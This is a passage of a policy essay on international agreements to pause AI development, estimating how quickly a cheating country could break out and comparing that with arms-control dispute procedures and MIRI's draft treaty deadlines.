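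Past smuggling offers a rough check on the 500,000 figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China. Hiding chips from inspectors who have a right to look for them is harder than getting them past customs, and smuggled chips are not necessarily in one place or under the government's control. Even so, these estimates show that 500,000 is not far-fetched.

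### Why the authors expect it to take many years

In the scenario, the pause is fully in place by 2030, when superintelligence is only about a year away in the version without a deal. One reader worked out that a covert project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to do one year of work.

The authors replied that computing power largely determines the speed of AI research, and the project has very little of it. Gan's model, in which research speed rises with the square root of computing power, allows a rough check. A project with one two-hundredth of the research chips would work at about one fourteenth of the speed, so it would need about 14 years to do a year's work. That is very close to the scenario's answer. This calculation is simpler than the authors' model, and it leaves out any growth in the project's stock of chips and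 anything the project learns from outside.

Estimates of breakout time could change completely depending on how much the state learns from outside. The follower in Gan's main example is so weak in research that it effectively has 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power, yet it catches up in 12 months. Alexander considers a country that has hidden 1.5 per cent of its computing power, and reports that the hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade". Gan's follower only has to match a leader that has stopped advancing, whereas Alexander's project has to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. But Gan's follower also gets most of its early progress from diffusion, by learning from outside.

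Plan A would make most AI research public, so covert projects could learn a good deal from it. One of its authors estimates that about 38 per cent of all progress would leak to covert projects in a form they could use. The figure would fall to 24 per cent if only selected auditors saw the research and passed on the parts relevant to safety, and to 7 per cent under strict secrecy. Plan A accepts the leakage because, it argues, governments can't write good safety rules for research that few people are allowed to see. It also favours getting most of the permitted progress from bigger data centres instead of better algorithms, since a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

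Several critics doubt that this would work. If thousands of researchers can still publish freely, one of them may discover a way of training AI that needs far fewer chips, and every covert project would have it the same day. Defenders of the plan answer that most improvements in algorithms depend on large amounts of computing power, and that companies would spend less on discoveries they could not keep to themselves. These are reasonable grounds to expect fewer such discoveries, but a single large one could invalidate the estimate. Alexander accepts a version of this worry, arguing that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between countries that distrust each other could be verified.

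The deal's start date also matters. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding. One author thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if it began after that point, because a hidden project would start with AI that could do much of the project's research.

### How likely a covert project is to win

The scenario puts the chance that its covert project stays hidden and moves fast enough at less than 10 per cent. One author's overall estimate of the risk that a covert project causes the deal to fail in its first ten years is higher, at about 20 per cent. The two numbers are compatible because the higher one covers every way events might unfold, including cases where the project has not yet won but is so far along that the other countries have to abandon their limits.

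The same author thinks the deal is more likely to fail than a covert project is to win. He cites a colleague's estimate of a roughly 50 per cent chance that the deal will break down or seriously weaken within ten years. If he is right, countries should worry more about an open return to racing than about a covert project, and Gan's shorter times are the better guide to an open race.

According to the scenario, a covert project is not worth attempting if its odds of success are below 10 per cent. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain even if the project never succeeded, because the deal would slow the United States down in the meantime. This is a fair criticism of the claim about deterrence. A government that wanted the deal anyway could consider the covert project worth trying even at low odds, though it would risk losing the deal if inspectors found the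 project. The objection doesn't affect how long the project would take.

### A proposal to design for two to three years

Governments could choose a breakout time and design an agreement around it, instead of estimating the breakout time of an agreement someone else has designed. The negotiators of the Iran deal did this, with a target of one year. A proposal from September 2026, written shortly before an expected meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, would do the same for AI, with a target of two to three years.

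The proposal counts an AI system as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. Governments would permit a system only if a skilled and well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous one. A harmless system could therefore be illegal if a cheater could use it to develop a dangerous one sooner than that.

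The target is this long mainly because breakout time is uncertain. AI helps researchers build better AI, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system may go much faster than an earlier fifth, and nobody knows how much faster. The target is meant to make it likely that there will be at least one year, which the proposal treats as enough time for slow institutions to react. An agreement designed to give three years might give only one, while an agreement designed to give one year might give only four months.

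The author contrasts this with uranium, where having half the material needed does not speed up production of the other half. Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium did shorten its breakout time, but officials could calculate by how much.

The world may already be past the limit. According to the proposal, AI could be one to two years from fully improving itself, in which case a pause at today's level would come too late and governments would have to roll back existing capabilities. The proposal suggests destroying the weights of some of the most advanced systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Weights are the numbers a system learns in training, and without them the company would have to train it again.

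The limits would also change over time. If someone leaked a more efficient way to train AI, governments would lower the permitted level to compensate. This would keep the breakout time roughly constant instead of letting it shrink as Gan describes. But governments would have to reopen the most contentious part of the agreement whenever researchers made progress, and agree each time on how large the advance was.

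### What shortens breakout time

The growing number of chips causes the decline in Gan's figures. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the two governments in the example would stop finding the agreement worthwhile in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

This problem is a deliberate trade-off in Plan A, which lets both countries build many more data centres during the slowdown, because inspectors can watch data centres and because extra chips allow companies to use safer but less efficient methods. This slows a covert breakout by leaving the hidden project further behind. But if the deal collapsed, an open breakout would be faster, because both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it.

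Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations because a dangerous system would take several times that many with existing algorithms. If someone then finds an algorithm ten times as efficient, a run within the limit could be enough to train such a system.

The covert project in Plan A could easily carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 500,000 of them working at 40 per cent of capacity would finish the run in about six days. That would not be enough to build a leading AI system unless the project already knew how to train one. Finding that out takes a great many experiments, though a project that obtained the method from somebody else could skip most of them.

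Gan assumes that, on the same chips, AI research goes ten times as fast with AI that surpasses human scientists as with AI that only automates machine learning engineering.

Even if AI only doubled the pace of research, a breakout that would otherwise take two years would take one. A country using its main data centres could get the full benefit, but a covert project would benefit less because it would have to choose between using its chips to run the AI systems doing the research and using them to train new ones.

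The pace of AI progress has already jumped once in recent years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A breakout estimate from early 2024 that extended the existing trend would have been badly out of date within two years.

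In Gan's model, how quickly a country could break out depends heavily on how advanced AI is when countries pause. Because better AI speeds up research, a leader at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and about three months to cover the second half. If countries paused at the halfway point, a leader that resumed at full speed would therefore need only about three months to reach that level.

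### What lengthens it

Taking away a follower's chips delays it less if it learns mostly from the leader than if it relies on its own research. In Gan's model, cutting the speed of the first kind of follower's own research by 25 per cent raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Under the model's square-root rule, that cut would mean taking away about 44 per cent of its chips. A follower that relies on its own research catches up in 4.4 months with the same computing power as the leader and in 6.0 months with half as much. Gan's formula gives about eight months for one with a quarter as much.

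Some critics of Plan A would go further and destroy a large share of existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. This would delay an open breakout by years, because a country would first have to rebuild the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks such a plan might be as good as Plan A, but that it would make hidden chips more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage while data centres are common, but if they had been destroyed, it might support the largest AI project on Earth, with years to improve its algorithms while other countries made no progress.

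Plan A aims for some of the same benefit while keeping the chips. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China would build its own in Canada, near the United States. If the deal broke down, neither country could defend its data centres, so each would destroy them rather than let the other take them, and both would fall back on smaller agreed stocks of chips at home. This would slow an open breakout considerably if it worked, but it depends on both governments destroying very valuable property during a crisis and on neither finding a way to keep it.

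Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader raises the follower's catch-up time to 14.9 months, a larger increase than the cut in research speed produces. In practice, slowing this diffusion means better security for weights and algorithms, which is hard to combine with Plan A's open research.

Deleting or rolling back models would lengthen breakout time, because a violator starting from a weaker system has more progress to make and less help from AI in making it. According to the September proposal, deletion and limits on chips can substitute for each other. An agreement that permits a stronger model with a given number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model with twice as many.

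However, deletion can't push a violator back below the best published model, because anyone may have a copy of that model's weights. The September proposal puts such models only six to eight months behind the leading private ones. A government might also keep a secret copy of the weights it claimed to have deleted, and a copy is much easier to hide than a data centre. Finally, the researchers would still know how they built the deleted system, so rebuilding it would take them less time.

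### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates. Those for a large-scale breakout give the time to match or pass a paused rival, while those for a covert project give the time to reach much more powerful AI, so they differ partly because their end points differ.

| Estimate | Time | Main assumptions | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, weaker follower | 12 months at the start of a pause, 8.61 after one year, 5.74 after two | Six months behind; learns mostly from the leader; computing power doubles every six months | Draws level with the paused leader |
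| Gan, follower with equal computing power | 4.4 months at the start, 2.37 after one year, 1.22 after two | Six months behind; learns nothing from the leader | Draws level with the paused leader |
| Gan, equal countries | 12 months at the start, 7.02 after one year, 3.86 after two | Equal AI and equal computing power | Gains a lead worth the first 12 months of unpaused progress |
| Covert project in Plan A | About 14 years, on one reader's calculation | 500,000 H100-equivalents hidden; slow progress in algorithms | Superintelligence |
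| *Introducing Plan A* | More than ten years | 1.5% of a country's computing power hidden | An intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage |
| Proposal of September 2026 | Two to three years, as a target | Limits on chips; some existing models deleted | AI that improves itself without help or enables a biological attack |

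## Whether past procedures, or those drafted for AI, would act in time

A response comes in time if governments detect the violation, decide what to do and act before the violator can break out. By that test, governments have so far been much too slow for a large-scale AI breakout. In the arms control cases that led to a response, they took 52 to 77 months from detection to the first measure aimed at the violation. In Gan's model, a country that secretly restarts its main AI programme catches up with a paused rival within 12 months, and in the worst case in a little over one month. Even with instant detection, the quickest past response would have come at least 40 months too late.

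Designing an agreement for a longer breakout time would narrow the gap but not close it. The September 2026 proposal aims for two to three years, and even the quickest past response took 16 months longer than the upper end of that range.

A covert project on hidden chips, by contrast, would take more than ten years, according to published estimates. If governments detected and answered it as slowly as they did the Krasnoyarsk radar, the first response would come nine years after the violation began. At the pace of the 9M729 dispute, it would take almost nine and a half. Either response would come shortly before the project finished. At the pace of the first Iranian dispute, the response would come too late, since more than 15 years passed between the undeclared uranium import and the first UN sanctions. Even a response in year nine might be too weak to stop a project due to finish in year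 eleven.

### What the written deadlines allow

The written procedures allowed governments to move much faster than they did. The table compares the AI estimates with the written periods from the Iran deal and the INF dispute, and with the length of the quickest full dispute. Each cell shows how many months a violation could go undetected and still leave time for the procedure to finish.

| Breakout time | Quickest full dispute (52 months) | Snapback (30 days) | INF ultimatum (60 days) | Iran deal procedure (65 days) | INF ultimatum to withdrawal (8 months) |
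|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker follower, start of pause: 12 months | Too late | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| Same, after one year: 8.61 months | Too late | 7.6 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Same, after two years: 5.74 months | Too late | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | Too late |
| Equal computing power, start of pause: 4.4 months | Too late | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | Too late |
| Same, after two years: 1.22 months | Too late | 0.2 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
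| Design target, lower end: 24 months | Too late | 23 | 22 | 22 | 16 |
| Design target, upper end: 36 months | Too late | 35 | 34 | 34 | 28 |
| Covert project: at least 120 months | 68 | 119 | 118 | 118 | 112 |

With instant detection, the three short procedures would finish in time in almost every case. If detection took four months, all four written procedures would still finish before a 12-month breakout, the longest with about two days to spare. The eight-month exit would be too slow for a breakout of 8.61 months, only the 30-day vote would be fast enough for one of 5.74 months, and none would be fast enough for one of 4.4 months. If detection took three years, as it did with the 9M729, even a 30-day procedure would finish too late for the three-year design target.

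How long detection takes probably depends on the kind of breakout. A country that restarts its main data centres has to do so in front of any inspectors stationed there or expel them, and expelling them would also raise the alarm. Hidden chips are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Satellites reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but may miss smaller ones. So the breakouts that are hardest to detect should also be the slowest. That helps as long as a covert project needs many years. If it learned enough from outside to need only two or three, the breakout would be fairly short but would still take a long time to detect.

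The written periods also make the procedures look faster than they were, because they start late. Washington's 60 days began more than five years after it first complained to Russia. The 65 days of the Iran deal began with a formal complaint, and the parties suspended the time limits after ten days. Governments could act within the written periods if they had already made up their minds, but the full disputes took longer in practice. An AI dispute could take anywhere from two months to six years, and that range is too wide to tell whether the response would come in time.

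### Were governments slow because they could afford to be?

One objection to using past disputes as a guide is that governments took years to resolve them because they had that much time. The Krasnoyarsk radar was three to four years from operating when Reagan's advisers debated it, and Russia needed more than eight years after first testing the 9M729 missile to deploy it. Governments sometimes moved faster when the danger looked more immediate. For example, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons 24 days after the attack on Ghouta.

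The objection is reasonable, but governments would have to act much faster than they have in the past. If detection takes four months, a 12-month breakout would leave them eight months to do what previously took at least 52, so they would have to work 6.5 times as fast as in the quickest past case. For a 5.74-month breakout, they would have to work about 30 times as fast. For the design target of two to three years, they would have to work 1.6 to 2.6 times as fast, which seems much more achievable.

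Iran is a partial counterexample. Its breakout time fell from a year to less than a week, and the Europeans still waited to trigger snapback until their right to do so was about to expire.

Iran is only a partial counterexample because it never made a dash for a bomb, and sanctions were not the last line of defence against one. But the case does show that a shorter breakout time does not necessarily make diplomats act faster. It may even slow them down, since a violator that is further along has more to threaten them with. European states held back partly because they feared Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

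Iran's breakout time also fell because Iran was breaking the deal, but in Gan's model an accuser could lose half its response window even when both countries comply.

Governments would also have to agree that they faced an emergency, and AI breakout estimates are much less certain than those for uranium. Daley gives an example from the debate over a nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how much this would help a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban picked the assumptions that made cheating look easy, and supporters stressed how hard it would be. Officials who want to wait could similarly choose an AI breakout estimate long enough to justify waiting.

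### Restarting without waiting for a ruling

Another objection is that a country can respond without winning a dispute, or even finishing one. If the leader in a paused AI race believes its rival has cheated, the leader can resume developing AI without a council's agreement. It needs only enough evidence to convince itself. Gan assumes this response, which removes most of the steps that made past disputes long.

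Letting the accuser respond alone does not remove all of the delays. The 52 to 77 months measure the time to the first response, not to resolution, and the accuser could have made some of the slowest responses alone. The INF Treaty had always allowed the Pentagon to research a missile to match the 9M729, but Washington did not announce this research until 40 months after it found Russia in violation. A restart should be quicker, because AI companies would probably be much keener to restart than the Pentagon was to build a missile it had not planned for. But somebody would still have to judge the evidence and order the restart.

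Restarting also takes time, since a company has to bring its researchers back and reassign its chips. With an instant restart, the agreement in Gan's main example stays worthwhile until month 18.9 of the pause. Each month that restarting takes shortens this by about four months, to month 14.8 for a one-month restart and month 10.9 for a two-month restart.

Whether the leader would restart depends on how dangerous it thinks a race is. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A betrayed leader therefore restarts, because 1.0 is better than 0.6. But Gan also tries the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which an immediate race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause carries 2.3 per cent. The leader would then do better to keep waiting, even after catching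 its rival cheating, because joining the race would probably be a disaster for everyone. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race easier to survive. With these risks and the standard monitoring cost, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The threat to restart is weakest for governments that most fear AI itself, and those are presumably the ones most likely to sign. The threat is better suited to an agreement whose parties mainly fear losing to each other.

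False alarms are a further problem, which Gan leaves out by assuming that every finding is true. In 1975 American analysts had time to trace flashes they suspected were Soviet lasers to broken gas pipelines. A government that has to restart within weeks of its first suspicion will sometimes end an agreement that nobody has broken, and its rival would then have good reason to restart too.

Legal waiting periods can add further delay. Under the Vienna Convention, a party that wants to suspend a treaty normally has to wait three months for objections. Notice periods for withdrawal vary more. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, based on a different danger, that a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips and started to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay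 ahead. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. But Gan's follower with equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months, which would leave members about 12 days to detect the violation and decide to leave. A government that thought its survival was at stake would probably not wait for the notice period to end, but it would then be breaking the agreement too.

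### The deadlines in one draft AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's 15 articles and the precedents for each. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Articles X to XII cover inspections, disputes and the use of force.

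Under Article XI, the accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the accuser's complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which requires an answer "not later than 10 days after the request". They halved the time because developments in software spread quickly, and they think five days may still be too long.

If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the dispute goes to an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, so it takes no action if its members disagree. The table shows which stages have a deadline and what happens if the two sides don't agree.

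| Stage | Deadline | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the complaint | 36 hours | The draft gives no penalty for silence |
| Explaining the suspicious activity | 5 days | The accuser can go to the Council |
| Approving a challenge inspection | None | No inspection |
| Opening the site to inspectors | 24 hours after the Council calls for it | The draft gives no penalty for refusal |
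| Finding a violation | None | No finding |
| Calling for sanctions or the surrender of chips | None | No joint response |
| Reviewing one party's use of force | None | No ruling |

The draft sets deadlines for the steps that the accused has to take, but none for the decisions. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft suggests that the Council could act as "a neutral arbitrator". That might work in a dispute with a third country, but in a dispute between the United States and China, the Council would consist of the accuser and the accused, much like the commission that handled the Krasnoyarsk radar.

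Scher and colleagues say they chose timelines of hours and days in the hope that parties would wait for a ruling before using force. But under the draft, either of the two main parties can prevent any ruling.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles a challenge

The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI took its challenge inspections, has a different default. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless the Convention's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request, by a three-quarters majority of all its members. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. As with snapback, deadlock works against the accused, because the inspection then goes ahead.

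The Convention also sets a timetable for access. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. After they arrive, it must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours and let them in within 108 hours, though it can shield equipment unrelated to the complaint. With the minimum notice, the deadline for letting them in is five days after the country is notified. The accuser does not have to ask for an explanation first.

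MIRI's draft is stricter about access, which the accused must give within 24 hours. But those 24 hours begin only when the Council calls for the inspection, which requires consensus, and the accused sits on the Council. The draft therefore lets the accused block an inspection, giving up the most useful feature of its model. An obvious reason is that neither Washington nor Beijing would easily accept inspections it could not stop. The timetable for chemical weapons inspections, however, is largely untested, because no member demanded a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

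Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, removes the veto, so the accused can no longer block a challenge inspection alone. The Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority can approve an inspection. But the accuser still needs that majority, and there is no deadline for the vote. The IAEA's Board also decides by majority, and it took three years to reach its first finding against Iran and more than six to reach its second. For changes to technical limits, this version requires the Council to vote if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. Applying the same rule to inspections would supply the missing deadline.

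Other proposals are vaguer. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight that describe verification or enforcement in detail and found challenge inspections in six. They covered technical measures but not the bodies that would settle disputes, so their count does not show who would authorise an inspection or how soon. Daley calls for "a rapid challenge process", with chips that report on training runs in progress, but does not say how many days it should take. Friedman makes a related criticism of Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that however good the monitoring equipment is, the two governments would still have to trust the standards of evidence and the bodies that resolve disputes.

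### A violation under the draft, day by day

Suppose countries A and B are the two members of MIRI's Executive Council. B has hidden 50,000 H100-equivalents in six ordinary-looking buildings, each below the size that satellites reliably detect. It starts a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit. If the six sites together run at 40 per cent of capacity, which is optimistic for chips in separate buildings, the run will take 58 days.

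| Day | What happens | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B starts the run | |
| 30 | An engineer on the project tells A, and A notifies B and the Council | None |
| 31 | B acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours |
| 35 | B replies that the buildings run older AI systems for its armed forces | 5 days |
| 35 | A asks the Council for an inspection | None |
| 42 | B agrees, after a week of argument about who the inspectors will be | None |
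| 43 | The inspectors enter the buildings | 24 hours |
| 58 | The run finishes, unless someone has stopped it | |

A is lucky in this case, because an informer comes forward within a month and B lets the inspectors in. They arrive when the training run is about three quarters complete. They can report what they find, but the Council can't call it a violation without B's vote. The model will be finished in 15 days, and B can spend that time disputing the evidence and then copy the weights elsewhere.

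B could instead refuse on day 35. If it did, the draft gives the Council no further step to take, and the run would finish 23 days later. Article X does not require A to wait for B's explanation, so A could ask for an inspection on day 30, but the inspection would still need B's consent.

The result under the 15-member Council depends on how soon its members vote. If they approve the inspection on day 35, inspectors can be inside on day 36, with 22 days to spare, and a majority can then order B to give up the chips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, A would demand the inspection on day 30, and inspectors would be inside by about day 35, assuming little travel time. On these timelines, both procedures would get inspectors inside in time to catch the run in progress, but neither would force B to switch it off.

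The example also involves only six buildings. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the Council agrees to more. The covert project in Plan A has ten times as many chips as B, and would need 50 sites if each held no more than 10,000. Visiting them all at 20 inspections a year would take two and a half years. In practice, inspectors who confirmed the first few sites would hardly need to see the rest. But smaller sites would make the search harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might be able to do a large training run together. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres.

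### What A could do without B's vote

If B blocks the Council, A can still impose its own sanctions, though they would be unlikely to have an effect within 23 days. A can also withdraw, but the draft requires 12 months' notice, so A would not be free until about day 395 even if it gave notice on the day it learned of the run. During those months it would also have to hand over its own AI chips or make them unusable. A therefore cannot lawfully respond by restarting its own development, which is the response that Gan's model relies on. The rule makes sense if any country's superintelligence would be a catastrophe, because another racing country would then make matters worse.

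The remaining option is Article XII, which lets a party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips, and military strikes on data centres. The party should try sanctions and the Security Council first, except in an emergency. It does not need the Council's approval. The Council reviews the action afterwards by consensus, so the party can block a ruling against itself.

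Force is therefore the only strong response in the draft that the accused cannot veto, and the only one that might work within weeks. Scher and colleagues defend including it explicitly, arguing that a clear threat deters better and that written limits make abuse less likely. They may be right about deterrence, but if B blocked a dispute in the Council, that would push A towards attacking a nuclear-armed country on evidence that no inspector had confirmed. An attack might also end the inspections needed to judge its effect, as happened in Iran.

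Daley would add milder penalties, such as extra inspections or suspending the violator's access to the other side's markets. The parties would agree in advance on these penalties and on what counts as a significant breach. The Iran deal had neither milder penalties nor such a definition, and its one big penalty was so drastic that the Europeans put off using it for years. A small penalty is easier to impose early, though it would hardly stop a government that expected to win a decisive lead within weeks.

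MIRI's draft has much stronger defaults for the data centres that countries declare. Any training run of more than 10²² operations there needs written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, so the run does not start if they disagree. If the coalition's technical staff cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator has to switch the chips off, although either Council member can veto the staff's decision.

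Hardware could extend such defaults further. Finke describes agreements in which each country holds keys to the other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them, though Finke's analysis assumes that nobody has built such a system. Scher and colleagues mention two variants that they left out of their draft. Each side could install switches in the other's data centres that permanently shut down the chips, or new chips could come with locks that let them run only while several countries keep renewing a licence. Letting a licence lapse would work like snapback, without a finding or a vote, and the response would take only as long as the licence had left to run. With 30-day licences, the response would fit within every breakout time in Gan's table, though in the shortest case detection would have to be almost immediate.

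Koopmanschap and Barten found some kind of kill switch in four of their eight proposals and offline licensing in three. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed, including secure add-ons for chips, still needed years of research. Locks would also have to withstand tampering by a government that held the chips and had plenty of time to work on them. They would stop B's run only if B's 50,000 chips were new enough to have them.
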